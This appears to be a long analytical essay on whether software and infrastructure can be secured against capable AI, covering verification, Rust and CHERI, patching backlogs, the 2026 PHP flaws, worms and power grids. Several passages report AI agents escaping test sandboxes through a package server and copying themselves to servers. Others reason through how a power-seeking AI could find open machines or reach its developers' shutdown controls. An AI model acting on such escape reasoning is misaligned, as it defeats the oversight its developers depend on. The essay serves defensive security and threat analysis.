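| One program can't alter another's memory | Software, with a model of the processor | Yes |
| A DNA machine never makes a sequence on a fixed list | Software and a physical machine | Mostly, if the real machine matches its description |
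| A program never causes harm on any other computer | Software throughout the internet | Not in general |
| A new DNA sequence is harmless to people | The wider world | No |
| A message won't manipulate its reader | The wider world | No |

The guarantee about other computers is hard to prove even though it concerns only software. As another participant in the discussion explained, a programmer can specify what a program must do when attacked. But proving that the program could never harm any other system would require knowing every flaw in every system it might contact. Verification is therefore much better at protecting a computer from a hostile AI than at proving that the AI's own actions are harmless.

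### Verifying a small core first

If people can't verify everything, they can start with the parts the rest depends on. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, an article by the formal methods company Galois, proposes starting with components such as memory isolation, access control and cryptography. Galois wants to measure how well AI writes proofs, use AI to improve and connect existing verification tools, and then apply those tools to critical systems, including those that run AI.

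Verifying only a small core could save a great deal of money. At seL4's $400 per line, a core of 10,000 lines would cost $4 million to verify, compared with $4 billion for ten million lines. If the core keeps the other programs apart, a flaw in one of them does less damage. A hijacked photo viewer, for example, couldn't change the memory of a banking program.

Buterin made a related argument in a May 2026 essay. Inabinet reports that Buterin expects AI-assisted verification to help developers find flaws before release, and that he cites projects to verify particular parts of Ethereum, including the program that executes its transactions. This fits his earlier view that some bugs will remain in less important software. Buterin also warns that proofs can miss important assumptions and flaws in hardware or neighbouring systems, and that AI makes it easier to produce large amounts of insecure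 code. If unverified software grows faster than the verified core, attackers could have more targets than before.

Galois goes further and calls a proof "the last patch you need". The bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found suggest this is too optimistic unless the proof also covers the connections between the core and everything else. The core also can't stop a program from misusing permissions it already has. An intruder who takes over an email program can still read and send email, even if a verified kernel protects the rest of the computer.

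OpenAI's package server shows how difficult it can be to decide what the verified core should include. The server presumably needed internet access to fetch software, and the agents used that access after exploiting the flaw. A verified kernel underneath would have kept the server away from other programs' memory, but it would not have stopped the agents from using the server's internet connection. To prevent that, the verified core would have needed a filter that limited which outside computers the server could contact and what it could send them. Such a filter could be much smaller than the server, but OpenAI would have had to realise beforehand that its security depended on one.

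## What memory-safe languages prevent and what they leave

Memory-safe languages rule out fewer kinds of flaw than formal verification does, but they take much less work to use because programmers don't have to write a specification or a proof.

### How memory errors happen

A running program keeps its data in numbered memory locations. It often stores a location's number, called a pointer, so it can find the data again. In the programming language C, and often in its descendant C++, a pointer carries no record of how much memory the data occupies or whether the data is still there. If a program tries to access the 900th item in a list of eight, the computer calculates where a 900th item would be and reads or overwrites whatever is there.

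Use after free is another common memory error. Suppose a photo viewer closes a picture and releases its memory, and the computer reuses that memory for a list of files the viewer may open. If part of the viewer still has the old pointer and uses it to brighten a pixel, it changes the list instead. An attacker who made the picture may be able to control what the viewer writes there.

C leaves memory checks to programmers, partly because automatic checks take time and partly because an operating system needs direct control of memory. Programmers working on millions of lines of code inevitably miss some checks.

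Languages such as Java and Python prevent use-after-free bugs by managing memory automatically. As a program runs, a separate component finds data the program can no longer reach and releases only that data. These languages also check each list position against the list's length before using it. But searching for unreachable data takes time and can interrupt the program at a bad moment, so engineers rarely use these languages for kernels or software that controls hardware.

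Rust gives similar protection without that component. Each piece of data has one owner, usually a variable, and the program releases the memory when the owner goes out of use. Other parts of the program can borrow the data, but the compiler checks that no borrower outlasts the owner. It also allows either several borrowers that only read the data or a single borrower that can change it, so one part of the program can't delete an item while another is reading it. The compiler rejects this program:

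```
let r;
{
    let picture = load();
    r = &picture;      // r borrows the picture
}                      // the picture's memory is released here
show(r);               // r would point to released memory
```

A similar C program would usually compile, and might seem to work for years.

The compiler often can't determine which item of a list a program will access. A Rust program therefore checks the position while it runs, and normally stops if the position is past the end of the list. An attacker might still be able to use such a position to crash the program, but not to overwrite its data.

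Programmers can relax some of these rules by marking a block of code "unsafe". They need to do this to control hardware directly or to call code written in C, because the compiler can't check what happens there.

### The evidence from Android

Google began moving new work on its Android phone software to memory-safe languages around 2019 and left most of the old code in place. Memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024 (Google, 2024). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that this share fell below 20% in 2025.

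The number of memory errors fell too, so their share didn't shrink only because other flaws became more common. Google counted 223 in 2019 and 85 in 2022, according to the security company ThreatDown. Google projected 36 for 2024, based on 27 by September. If the counts and percentages cover the same flaws, Android had about 70 vulnerabilities of other kinds in 2019 and about 114 in 2024. The switch therefore seems to have removed most memory errors without reducing other kinds of vulnerabilities.

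Android has no control group, and Google was also making its older code safer during these years, so comparing languages within Android gives better evidence that the language matters. In 2022, Android had about 1.5 million lines of Rust, and Google (2022) had found no memory vulnerabilities in them. By late 2025 it had about 5 million lines, and Vander Stoep reported only one vulnerability, a buffer overflow that Google fixed before any public release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code.

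The Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws, and a rate based on a single flaw is very uncertain. But these limitations can't explain much of the gap, because even if people had found ten flaws instead of one, the rate would still be 500 times lower than for C and C++.

The figures also suggest that unsafe blocks don't undo Rust's benefits. About 4% of Android's Rust code, roughly 200,000 lines, is in such blocks. If those lines were as error-prone as C, they would contain about 200 memory vulnerabilities. Vander Stoep suggests that unsafe blocks have fewer because they leave most of Rust's checks on, reviewers examine them more closely, and programmers can wrap them in safe code that limits how the rest of the program uses them.

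The one known flaw was in an unsafe block, and a different protection made it harmless. Android's memory allocator, which hands out memory to programs, had surrounded the buffer with memory that programs can't access, so an overflow would have caused a crash instead of corrupting other data.

Google found that Rust sped programmers up, whereas security measures usually slow them down. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and engineers withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. The same engineers often write both languages, which makes the comparison fairer, although they may choose Rust for different kinds of work.

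Like Android, Google's browser project Chromium had a problem with memory errors, which ThreatDown reports account for 70% of its serious security bugs. Chromium's engineers have since switched to Rust code for reading PNG images, web fonts and JSON (a common data format). Code that reads these formats handles files from strangers, so an attacker can easily reach any flaw in it.

### Why changing only new code works

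Android's memory errors fell quickly even though most of its code was still in unsafe languages in 2024. Google explains this by the age of the code. Programmers introduce most vulnerabilities in new or recently changed code, then find and fix them over the following years. If flaws last λ years on average and disappear at a constant rate, the share still present after *t* years is:

*e*^(−*t*/λ)

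Vulnerabilities in Android and Chromium last about 2.5 years on average, so new code there has about 7.4 times as many per line as five-year-old code. A 2022 study of open-source software found longer lifetimes, which imply that new code has 3.4 times as many.

Suppose a system contains 1,000 undiscovered memory errors, and programmers add 400 a year and fix 400 a year, so the total stays at 1,000. If they start writing new code in a memory-safe language, they stop adding memory errors but continue to fix old ones, so the total falls.

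| Years after the switch | Errors left if programmers add none | Errors left if they still add 40 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2.5 | 368 | 431 |
| 5 | 135 | 222 |
| 10 | 18 | 116 |

Even a small amount of new unsafe code eventually matters more than all the old code, because it keeps the total number of memory errors from falling below 100. Google ran a more realistic simulation in which the amount of code doubled every six years and the switch to memory-safe languages took ten years. Memory errors still fell sharply by the end, although the system contained more unsafe code than at the start.

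This is encouraging for anyone trying to secure software before AI becomes more dangerous, but the calculation has two weaknesses. It assumes that people keep finding and fixing flaws, so it doesn't apply to a program whose maker has gone out of business. Researchers can also measure lifetimes only for flaws that somebody has found, and old code may contain subtle errors that human experts would never notice but a capable AI would. AI found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox when it was more than 20 years old, though some may have been in recent code. Defenders can use the same AI to shorten λ if they search before attackers do.

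### Translating the old code

Nobody has a reliable count of the C and C++ code still in use. The Linux kernel alone has about 40 million lines, nearly all in C. DARPA (2024) notes that C runs everything from smartphones to space vehicles, and that many long-lived US Department of Defense systems depend on it. *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Help Net Security, 2026), a news article on the US cybersecurity agency's review, notes that rewriting a large C or C++ system can take years and cost a lot.

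AI could make it much cheaper to rewrite C code in Rust. DARPA's programme Translating All C to Rust (TRACTOR) combines language models with older methods of analysing programs, and aims to match the quality and style of a skilled Rust programmer. Quality matters because a translator can easily produce Rust that compiles but provides little protection, because it keeps C's pointers inside unsafe blocks. Barrett-Wilt (2025), in *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*, reports a $5 million award under the programme to researchers at four universities, who aim to make the conversion verifiable.

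In The Great Refactor, a 2025 proposal for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry call for a new organisation to use AI to secure 100 million lines of important open-source code by 2030, mainly by translating it to Rust. This would cost about $100 million, or about $1 per line, compared with about $400 per line for designing, writing and verifying the seL4 microkernel by hand.

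AI agents have translated standalone programs of hundreds to thousands of lines reasonably well. Interpreters, which run code written in another language, are harder because many of their parts share complicated data, and Rust's ownership rules often force a translator to reorganise it. A newer agent-based system can translate interpreters into safe Rust that passes all the tests its users supply. It needs a person only for occasional design decisions, but translating an interpreter is still far from translating an operating system.

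A translated program can pass its tests and still behave differently from the original. If the original refused a login after five wrong passwords and no test covered this, the translation could drop the limit and still pass. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, Intel, 2026) describes work on testing at scale whether the original and the translation are equivalent. Proving equivalence could give stronger assurance but would add to the cost.

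Google's finding about age also suggests that translating everything could be risky. Many of the logic errors in old code have been fixed along with its memory errors, and a translation could introduce new ones. Google doesn't think it needs to rewrite all of its existing code, and has invested in making Rust work safely alongside C++. A sensible compromise is to translate the old code that attackers can reach most easily, as Chromium did, and leave the rest in place while its remaining errors are found and fixed.

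### Hardware protection for code that nobody rewrites

CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, protects C and C++ programs without translating them into a memory-safe language. On a CHERI processor, each pointer carries the limits of the memory it may reach and a list of what the program may do there. The processor checks both whenever the program uses the pointer. It also keeps a hidden mark on each valid pointer and removes the mark if the program tampers with the pointer, so an attacker can't forge a pointer from ordinary data.

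If a program tried to write to the 900th position in the eight-item list, an ordinary processor would do so, while a CHERI processor would find that the address was outside the pointer's limits and stop the program. Use after free is harder to prevent because the old pointer's limits may still look correct, so CHERI systems need additional software to find and cancel pointers to released memory.

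To use CHERI, engineers usually have to recompile the program and change a little of its code. In a 2021 trial by the Cambridge team, one engineer adapted about six million lines of desktop software in about three months by changing roughly 1,600 lines (0.026%). This is much less work than translating the software into another language, but existing processors can't perform CHERI's checks, so owners would have to replace their hardware. A flaw that CHERI blocks can still crash the program, which may be acceptable in a photo viewer but not in a chemical plant's controller.

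### How intrusions begin

Memory-safe languages do not prevent weaknesses unrelated to memory errors, such as easily guessed passwords. The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI*, an essay by the programmer Steve Newman, reports that in 2017 anyone could enter a sensitive system at the credit agency Equifax by typing "admin" as both the username and the password.

Records of real intrusions give a rough idea of how many attacks memory-safe languages would leave. The largest collection is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*. Among 19,905 breaches, excluding those caused by mistakes or by insiders misusing their access, 31% began with an exploited vulnerability. Phishing accounted for 16%, stolen or otherwise abused credentials for 13%, and pretexting, in which an attacker invents a story to win someone's trust, for 6%.

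*M-Trends 2026* (2026), from the Google-owned security company Mandiant, gives a similar figure from a different set of cases. Among the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025 whose first step it could identify, 32% began with exploits and 11% with phone calls or other live conversations that deceived employees. For example, one criminal group called help desks, pretended to be employees and asked for new passwords. Another 10% began with access that a different attacker had already gained, and 9% with stolen credentials.

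Only some exploits use memory errors. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025 and found that roughly 35% were memory errors. CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities also includes flaws that attackers used after a fix was available. In MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2026), a ranking based on that catalogue, three types of memory error account for 32 vulnerabilities, or about 18% of the total of 182 given in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2026). The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the ranking leaves out rarer types of memory error.

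A rough estimate of the share of intrusions that memory safety could prevent at the point of entry is the share that begin with an exploit multiplied by the share of exploited flaws that are memory errors. SecurityWeek reports Mandiant's separate figure for intrusions into cloud services.

| Intrusions | Began with an exploit | Began with a memory error, if 18% of exploits use one | Began with a memory error, if 35% do |
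|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | 31% | about 6% | about 11% |
| Mandiant, all cases | 32% | about 6% | about 11% |
| Mandiant, cloud services | 6% | about 1% | about 2% |

Replacing all C and C++ code with safe Rust might therefore have blocked the initial entry in about one intrusion in ten, or fewer. The share could be lower still, because attackers may use one flaw against thousands of organisations and another against only one. The three vulnerabilities that Mandiant saw exploited most often in 2025 were all in business software, and none was a memory error. Two let intruders bypass checks on their identity or permissions, and the third came from how a program rebuilt data received from outside.

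The same approach might prevent some of the other flaws. The most common type in MITRE's ranking is command injection, in which a program runs an attacker's text as an instruction. Programmers can prevent much of this with tools that always keep text and instructions apart. Google says it has used this approach to eliminate a related flaw in web pages. If engineers removed every exploitable flaw, they could close the initial way in for at most about a third of the intrusions in Verizon's and Mandiant's data, and the attackers could then turn to phishing or stolen passwords.

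The estimate covers only how attackers first get in. An attacker who gets in with a stolen password may then need a memory error in the operating system to take full control of the machine. Memory errors are also Google's most dangerous type of flaw on average, because they tend to be more severe and easier to reach remotely.

Nearly all of these attackers were people, who could choose between tricking an employee and exploiting a program. An AI confined to a sandbox might have no one to trick, so its escape could depend on a flaw in the software around it. Of the four browser sandbox escapes that Charrier and colleagues describe in detail, three relied on memory errors in the operating system or in software for the graphics chip. Four cases are a small sample, and OpenAI's agents got out through a package server instead. But the software that isolates programs from one another is often written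 in C, so memory safety could matter much more for containing an AI than it does for the average company.

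## Whether systems already in use can be repaired in time

Safer languages and machine-checked proofs protect only people who have replaced their old software, and many people will take years to replace it. Until then, defenders have to repair flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. They have to do this across a great many systems, and an intruder may need only one that is still flawed.

### The arithmetic of many weak targets

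Suppose each of 10,000 systems independently has a 0.1% chance of being open to an intruder. The chance that all of them are closed is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%, so the chance that at least one is open is more than 99.99%.

| Chance that each system is open | Average number open | Chance that at least one is open | Chance that one particular system is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | almost 100% | 1% |
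| 0.1% | 10 | over 99.99% | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 63% | 0.01% |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 10% | 0.001% |

If engineers cut the chance of a break-in at each of 10,000 systems from 0.1% to 0.01%, an intruder who could try them all would still have about a 63% chance of getting into at least one, assuming the chances are independent.

This almost settles the question when any machine will do. An AI that wants somewhere to keep a copy of itself can try thousands of servers and skip the ones it can't break into, much as Anthropic's research model did during its test. An AI that needs a lot of computing power has worse odds. If each of 10,000 systems has a 0.1% chance of being open, it would find ten on average, with only about a 0.3% chance of finding 20 or more. Ten neglected web servers might not be enough to run a large model.

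An AI may instead need one particular system, such as the controls its developers would use to shut it down. Flaws in the other 9,999 systems then help only if one of those systems gives access to the target, which might happen in a badly arranged network. If an intruder on any of a company's 10,000 laptops and servers can reach the shutdown controls, the AI's chance of reaching them is again above 99.99%, compared with 0.1% if the controls are isolated.

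Many real systems run the same software, so their flaws aren't independent. If all 10,000 systems ran one program with a 0.1% chance of containing an exploitable flaw, there would be a 99.9% chance that none could be broken into and a 0.1% chance that all could. The average number of vulnerable systems would still be ten. Shared software therefore makes break-ins rarer but much larger, and a single repair can protect everyone who installs it.

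### Finding flaws and fixing them

To repair a flaw, someone has to find it, confirm that it is real and tell the software's maintainers. The maintainers write and release a fix, called a patch, which owners then have to install. By convention, whoever finds a flaw keeps the details secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch comes out if that happens sooner.

AI has made it cheap to look for flaws, the first step in repairing them. *The Day After the Zero-Days* puts the cost of an AI audit at tens to low hundreds of dollars. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, October 2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier and two colleagues warned that defenders could no longer assume they would have time to patch a flaw once people knew about it. A patch can even help attackers, who may find the flaw by comparing the new code with the old. Anthropic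 found that Mythos Preview could write exploits for publicly known flaws that many owners hadn't yet patched.

The largest public record of AI-assisted repair comes from Project Glasswing. Anthropic started it in April 2026 so that about 50 partners could use Mythos Preview on important software before models with similar capabilities became common. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about the first month. Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects. The table covers this open-source work, combining figures from Anthropic, the industry group Cloud Security Alliance and Anthropic's dashboard (2026).

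| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws known to have a patch | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the backlog of unpatched flaws tripled. Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day over that period, and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the existing backlog. The situation may be better than these figures suggest, because some reports were very recent and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

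Much of the delay comes before maintainers hear about a flaw. Six outside security firms check the AI's findings for Anthropic, and by November they had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 findings. They confirmed 94% of those they reviewed. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 findings to maintainers without this check. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and in May serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

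Companies can fix software faster when the code is their own. Users of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that finds vulnerabilities and suggests fixes, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, or about 100 a day.

The backlog may also look more dangerous than it is. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same flaws. In September the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, while Anthropic's detailed ledger showed 202. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* calls the data "fishy" and objects that Anthropic has withheld details. These are good reasons to distrust the exact totals, but the critics agree with Anthropic that people are finding flaws much faster than they are fixing them.

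Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the software's maintainers release a fix, so some flaws counted as patched remain open on systems whose owners haven't installed the fix.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a free programming language that runs about 70% of the world's websites. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) recounts that researchers noticed several flaws in it in 2024 but couldn't exploit them, so nobody fixed them. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the small team that maintains PHP had known about the problem for two years.

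In early August 2026 the security company Calif, working with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found a way to take over a server by exploiting two flaws. A small group kept the discovery secret for about ten weeks while it prepared a fix. Pearlman (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that the fix changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. The group planned to give it to the largest web hosts first and release it to everyone on 21 October.

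Details of the flaws began to leak the day before. Their reference numbers appeared on forums with a severity score of 10 out of 10, although the real score was 9.2. Calif then accidentally published a video of its exploit. The next morning another company, Chainguard, released software that already contained the fix.

At least one attacker seems to have known about the flaws earlier. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects statements from companies that were watching for attacks. Amazon recorded an attempt on 17 October against one of its honeypots, which are decoy systems meant to attract intruders. It doesn't know how the attacker had learned about the flaws. Amazon also found attack code about 12 hours before the patches came out.

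PHP released the patches on schedule, and many websites went offline as a precaution until they could install them. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the right package and how to tell whether it had installed.

Accounts differ on how many attacks followed. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports mass activity soon after the release, while the security company Wiz saw only a limited number of attempts. An attack succeeded against another honeypot within days. On 25 October the security company Dream found traces of an apparently Chinese, AI-assisted campaign that had taken full control of 25 servers, including some in an environment affiliated with the US government. The PHP flaws gave intruders only PHP's own permissions,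 so these attackers also exploited a flaw in the operating system's kernel. A verified kernel might have prevented that step.

Twenty-five servers is very few for software this common, and Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. Whittaker thinks the early warning to large hosts worked, but that defenders were also lucky because the flaws were hard to exploit. The exploit worked on quiet test machines but was unreliable on busy servers, where other visitors' requests kept changing the conditions it depended on. A flaw that was easier to exploit might have caused far more damage with the same leak and the same patches.

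The case is less reassuring about a misaligned AI than about criminals. Secrecy protected websites for ten weeks because few people could find the exploit. An AI able to find it without help could have used it throughout that time, when no patch existed. The time available for repair therefore starts when some AI can exploit a flaw, which may be well before anyone announces the flaw.

PHP also runs inside old routers, storage devices and office equipment. Security writer Adrian Sanabria considers these a low priority as long as outsiders can't reach them. That is sensible advice for owners with limited time, but blocking outside access wouldn't by itself keep an AI already working inside an office network from reaching these devices.

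### Organisations that fall behind

Large web hosts have staff who can install an emergency patch within hours, but most organisations don't. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) call companies with old software and too few security staff "trailing-edge organizations". In a British government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), and 19% had trained any staff in cybersecurity in the previous year.

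Murphy and Stone argue that many of these companies have escaped attack because attackers haven't had time for them. Suppose breaking into a small firm takes $3,000 worth of an expert's time and brings in $500 on average, so a criminal has no reason to try. If AI lowers the cost to $50, the firm becomes worth attacking, although its security hasn't changed. Manheim, in *Security Complacency Meets Frontier AI*, calls the old situation "secure by apathy". An AI seeking power might attack even when a criminal wouldn't, because it could value a place to run or a route into a larger company more than money.

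AI also shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and the first attacks. Murphy and Stone conclude that catching up with today's best defenders won't be enough, because companies will soon have to patch faster than those defenders do now. They expect many companies to invest only after an attack has cost them a lot of money.

Murphy and Stone underrate what the best defenders can do for everyone else, though they accept that some protection reaches the customers of large technology companies. The web host DreamHost, for example, installed the PHP patches across its whole network, so its customers didn't have to do it themselves. Organisations that run their own servers or depend on unusual old software get much less of this help.

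### How much damage AI-assisted worms could do

A worm is a program that spreads from one computer to another by itself. In 2017 two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, destroyed or locked data around the world. Halstead and Righetti estimate in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026) that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion. Both used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch a month before the leak, but many computer owners hadn't installed it.

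Halstead and Righetti, of the AI policy research organisation GovAI, call an exploit "elite" if it affects widely used software, gives an attacker extensive remote control and spreads without anyone having to click on anything. They think developing one is by far the hardest part of making a worm, which would explain why states rather than lone hackers have been behind recent major worms.

Their risk model combines estimates of how many attackers could make a destructive worm, how many would be willing to release it and how much damage it would do. They also surveyed cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters between July 2025 and January 2026, with 17 to 21 people in each round. Respondents compared a world where AI stopped improving with one where anyone could download an AI without safeguards. With that AI, a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers could develop an elite exploit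 in three months of full-time work.

In the second world, the model puts the additional expected damage from the first major worm at roughly $1–10 billion a year. The survey's median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

These figures are rough, come from a small group, and may already be out of date. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031, and the median forecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative because of Mythos. They don't think AI has reached the level yet, since nobody has released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards.

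Survey respondents also considered what would happen if trusted defenders got the AI four months before everyone else. The typical respondent thought this would lower the risk, but several doubted that four months would be enough. Project Glasswing somewhat supports their doubts, since only 12% of the reported open-source flaws had a known patch almost seven months after it began. But defenders could use a head start to fix the flaws most suitable for worms first.

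The model concerns people who want to cause damage, so it doesn't estimate the chance of an AI takeover. A worm that wipes computers destroys machines that a power-seeking AI might want to use. But the same kind of exploit could spread copies of an AI, as in Steinhardt's story about a runaway cyberattack and Dubber and Lazar's account of military agents.

### Schneier's case for the defender

In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Schneier and Barath Raghavan, like Buterin, expect AI to favour defenders eventually, though perhaps only after "a few years of constant hacks". They distinguish systems by how easily people can confirm and repair their flaws. Phones, browsers and major internet services are easy to update. Fridges, cars and industrial equipment often aren't, so Schneier and Raghavan recommend putting them behind a strict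 firewall. In large cloud systems, thousands of services interact and it can be hard to tell whether a suspected flaw is real, so they would give each part only the access it needs.

A simple calculation shows how AI could help attackers first and defenders later. Murphy and Stone describe the reasoning behind it, which comes from a 2019 paper by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe. A system contains a limited number of flaws, and an attacker can use only those that the defender hasn't found and fixed. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability *p*, and their searches are independent. The average number that the attacker can use is

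100 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

| Share of flaws the attacker finds | Usable flaws if the defender finds the same share | Usable flaws if the defender still finds only 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 25 | 45 |
| 90% | 9 | 81 |
| 99% | about 1 | about 89 |

The number of usable flaws rises from 9 to 25 and then falls almost to zero for a defender who keeps up, but it keeps rising for one who doesn't. Schneier's optimism and Murphy and Stone's pessimism are therefore compatible, as they apply mainly to different organisations. The calculation leaves out new flaws and delays in installing patches, both of which help the attacker. It also assumes that the two sides search independently. If both use similar AI, they may find the same flaws, which would help whichever side searched first.

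Schneier's optimism depends on fixes reaching users quickly, as they had to with the Firefox bugs. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (Schneier on Security), he adds that AI may not patch flaws as easily as it finds them, and that large organisations hesitate to install patches because updates can break systems they depend on. AI might help by testing each patch on a copy of those systems first. If it can't, attackers will concentrate on old software that nobody repairs, and defenders will have to rely on AI that monitors incoming data and blocks attacks. Even if the repairs succeed, Schneier expects attackers to switch to deceiving people and stealing credentials.

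*Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, on Schneier on Security, argues that AI companies can't delay the dangerous period for long by restricting their models, because people will share capable open models without such restrictions. By its estimate, monitoring users for malicious requests could gain "a few months at best".

A few years of constant hacks might be tolerable if the attackers were ordinary criminals. For takeover, the timing matters more than whether attackers or defenders win in the end, because AI companies may build the first systems capable of seeking power during those years, when old flaws are easy to find and many owners haven't repaired them.

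### Why insecure products keep selling

Engineers have known for decades how to write fairly secure software, as Overcoming Bias' *The Coming Hackastrophe* points out, but developers have usually been in too much of a hurry to sell their products. The market rewards that hurry because buyers can't judge how secure a product is. Someone choosing between two home cameras can compare price and picture quality, but can't tell which maker checked its code. If the careful maker charges $20 more, it will probably lose customers to the careless one.

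Much of the harm from poor security also falls on other people. If an intruder takes over the cheap camera and uses it to attack a hospital, the camera may keep working perfectly. Its owner notices nothing, and its maker may pay nothing. Murphy and Stone note that companies are rarely liable for the wider losses their breaches cause, such as those from leaked card numbers.

Free software has a different problem, which is that the companies relying on it can each leave the others to pay for maintenance. Companies around the world use PHP, for example, but Whittaker reports that it is getting more bug reports while the number of contributors stays about the same. CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, attributes the current surge in reports to forty years of postponed engineering work.

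Better tools alone won't change these incentives. A contributor to the security mailing list Dailydave argues that the technical answers are known but "don't stick", and so now favours regulation.

The European Union has gone furthest with its Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law covering most products that contain software or connect to a network. From September 2026, makers must report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using it. From December 2027, they must also design products securely and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. The law should help with both problems, since every maker it covers will have to meet a minimum standard and pay for repairs.

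A revised EU directive on product liability applies from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets people claim compensation for certain harms caused by a defect, including a missing security update. It doesn't cover business losses, and it exempts free software developed outside commercial activity.

In the United States, by contrast, a June 2025 executive order dropped a planned requirement for companies that sell software to the government to submit evidence that they had developed it securely.

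The European rules will do more for future products than for those already in use. The new liability rules cover only products that go on sale after the rules take effect, and the Cyber Resilience Act's main duties apply to older products only if someone substantially changes them. The Act requires the maker of a router sold in 2020 to report attacks that exploit the router's flaws, but not to repair those flaws.

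## What securing power grids, water systems and AI data centres would take

Power companies and waterworks depend on machines built long before 2020. In a water treatment plant, a small industrial computer called a controller reads the chlorine level from a sensor and adjusts a pump to keep it on target. An intruder who takes over the controller might poison people, which is a greater danger than the theft or loss of data from an office computer.

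### Why industrial equipment is hard to secure

Utilities often keep a controller for decades, because the pumps and switches it operates last that long. Installing an update can mean restarting the controller, so a plant may have to wait for planned maintenance. Its engineers first have to check that the update won't disturb the controller's timing, because a pause at the wrong moment could do more harm than the flaw the update fixes.

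Many controllers also use communication protocols designed when only machines in the same building could send commands. Modbus, a protocol from 1979 that is still common, has no built-in way to check who sent a message. If a controller receives a valid command to open a valve, it does so whether the sender is an operator or an intruder. Formal verification of the controller's software wouldn't prevent this, because opening the valve on command is part of the software's specification.

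Engineers therefore rely heavily on defences around the controller. They can separate the control network from the office network and the internet, so that an intruder who steals a clerk's password can't reach the pumps. If the office needs data from the plant, they can install a data diode, a link whose hardware carries signals in only one direction. The office can then see the chlorine level, but an attacker can't send a command back through the link, even by exploiting a software flaw. Engineers can't use the link to fix a problem from home either.

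Some protections are physical and don't depend on computers. A spring-loaded valve releases steam when the pressure gets too high, and a chlorine pump can be too small to deliver a dangerous dose. These limits work even against an AI that the owner has authorised to run the plant. But many of them protect people by stopping the equipment, so they can prevent an explosion and still leave an outage. To restore service, a utility may need staff who can operate the equipment by hand.

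### The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three regional power companies in Ukraine. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, based its account, *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, on interviews with staff because investigators couldn't examine the technical evidence themselves. The attackers struck all three companies within 30 minutes. They logged in remotely, apparently with genuine credentials, and opened circuit breakers using the companies' own software. They also erased files and damaged communications equipment to slow the repairs. The US government later blamed Russian state hackers.

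*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training organisation SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, found no sign that the attackers had exploited a software vulnerability. They sent employees deceptive emails with malicious documents attached, then stole passwords from office computers. Remote access to the control networks apparently required only a password, and nobody seems to have monitored those networks for unusual activity. The attackers may have spent six months or more preparing.

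Staff restored power within one to six hours by travelling to the substations and closing the breakers by hand, according to OT Security Notes (2026), a set of university lecture notes. Recovering all the computer systems took months. SANS and E-ISAC rated the overall effect on Ukraine's power system as low, because the outage was short and affected a small share of the country's customers.

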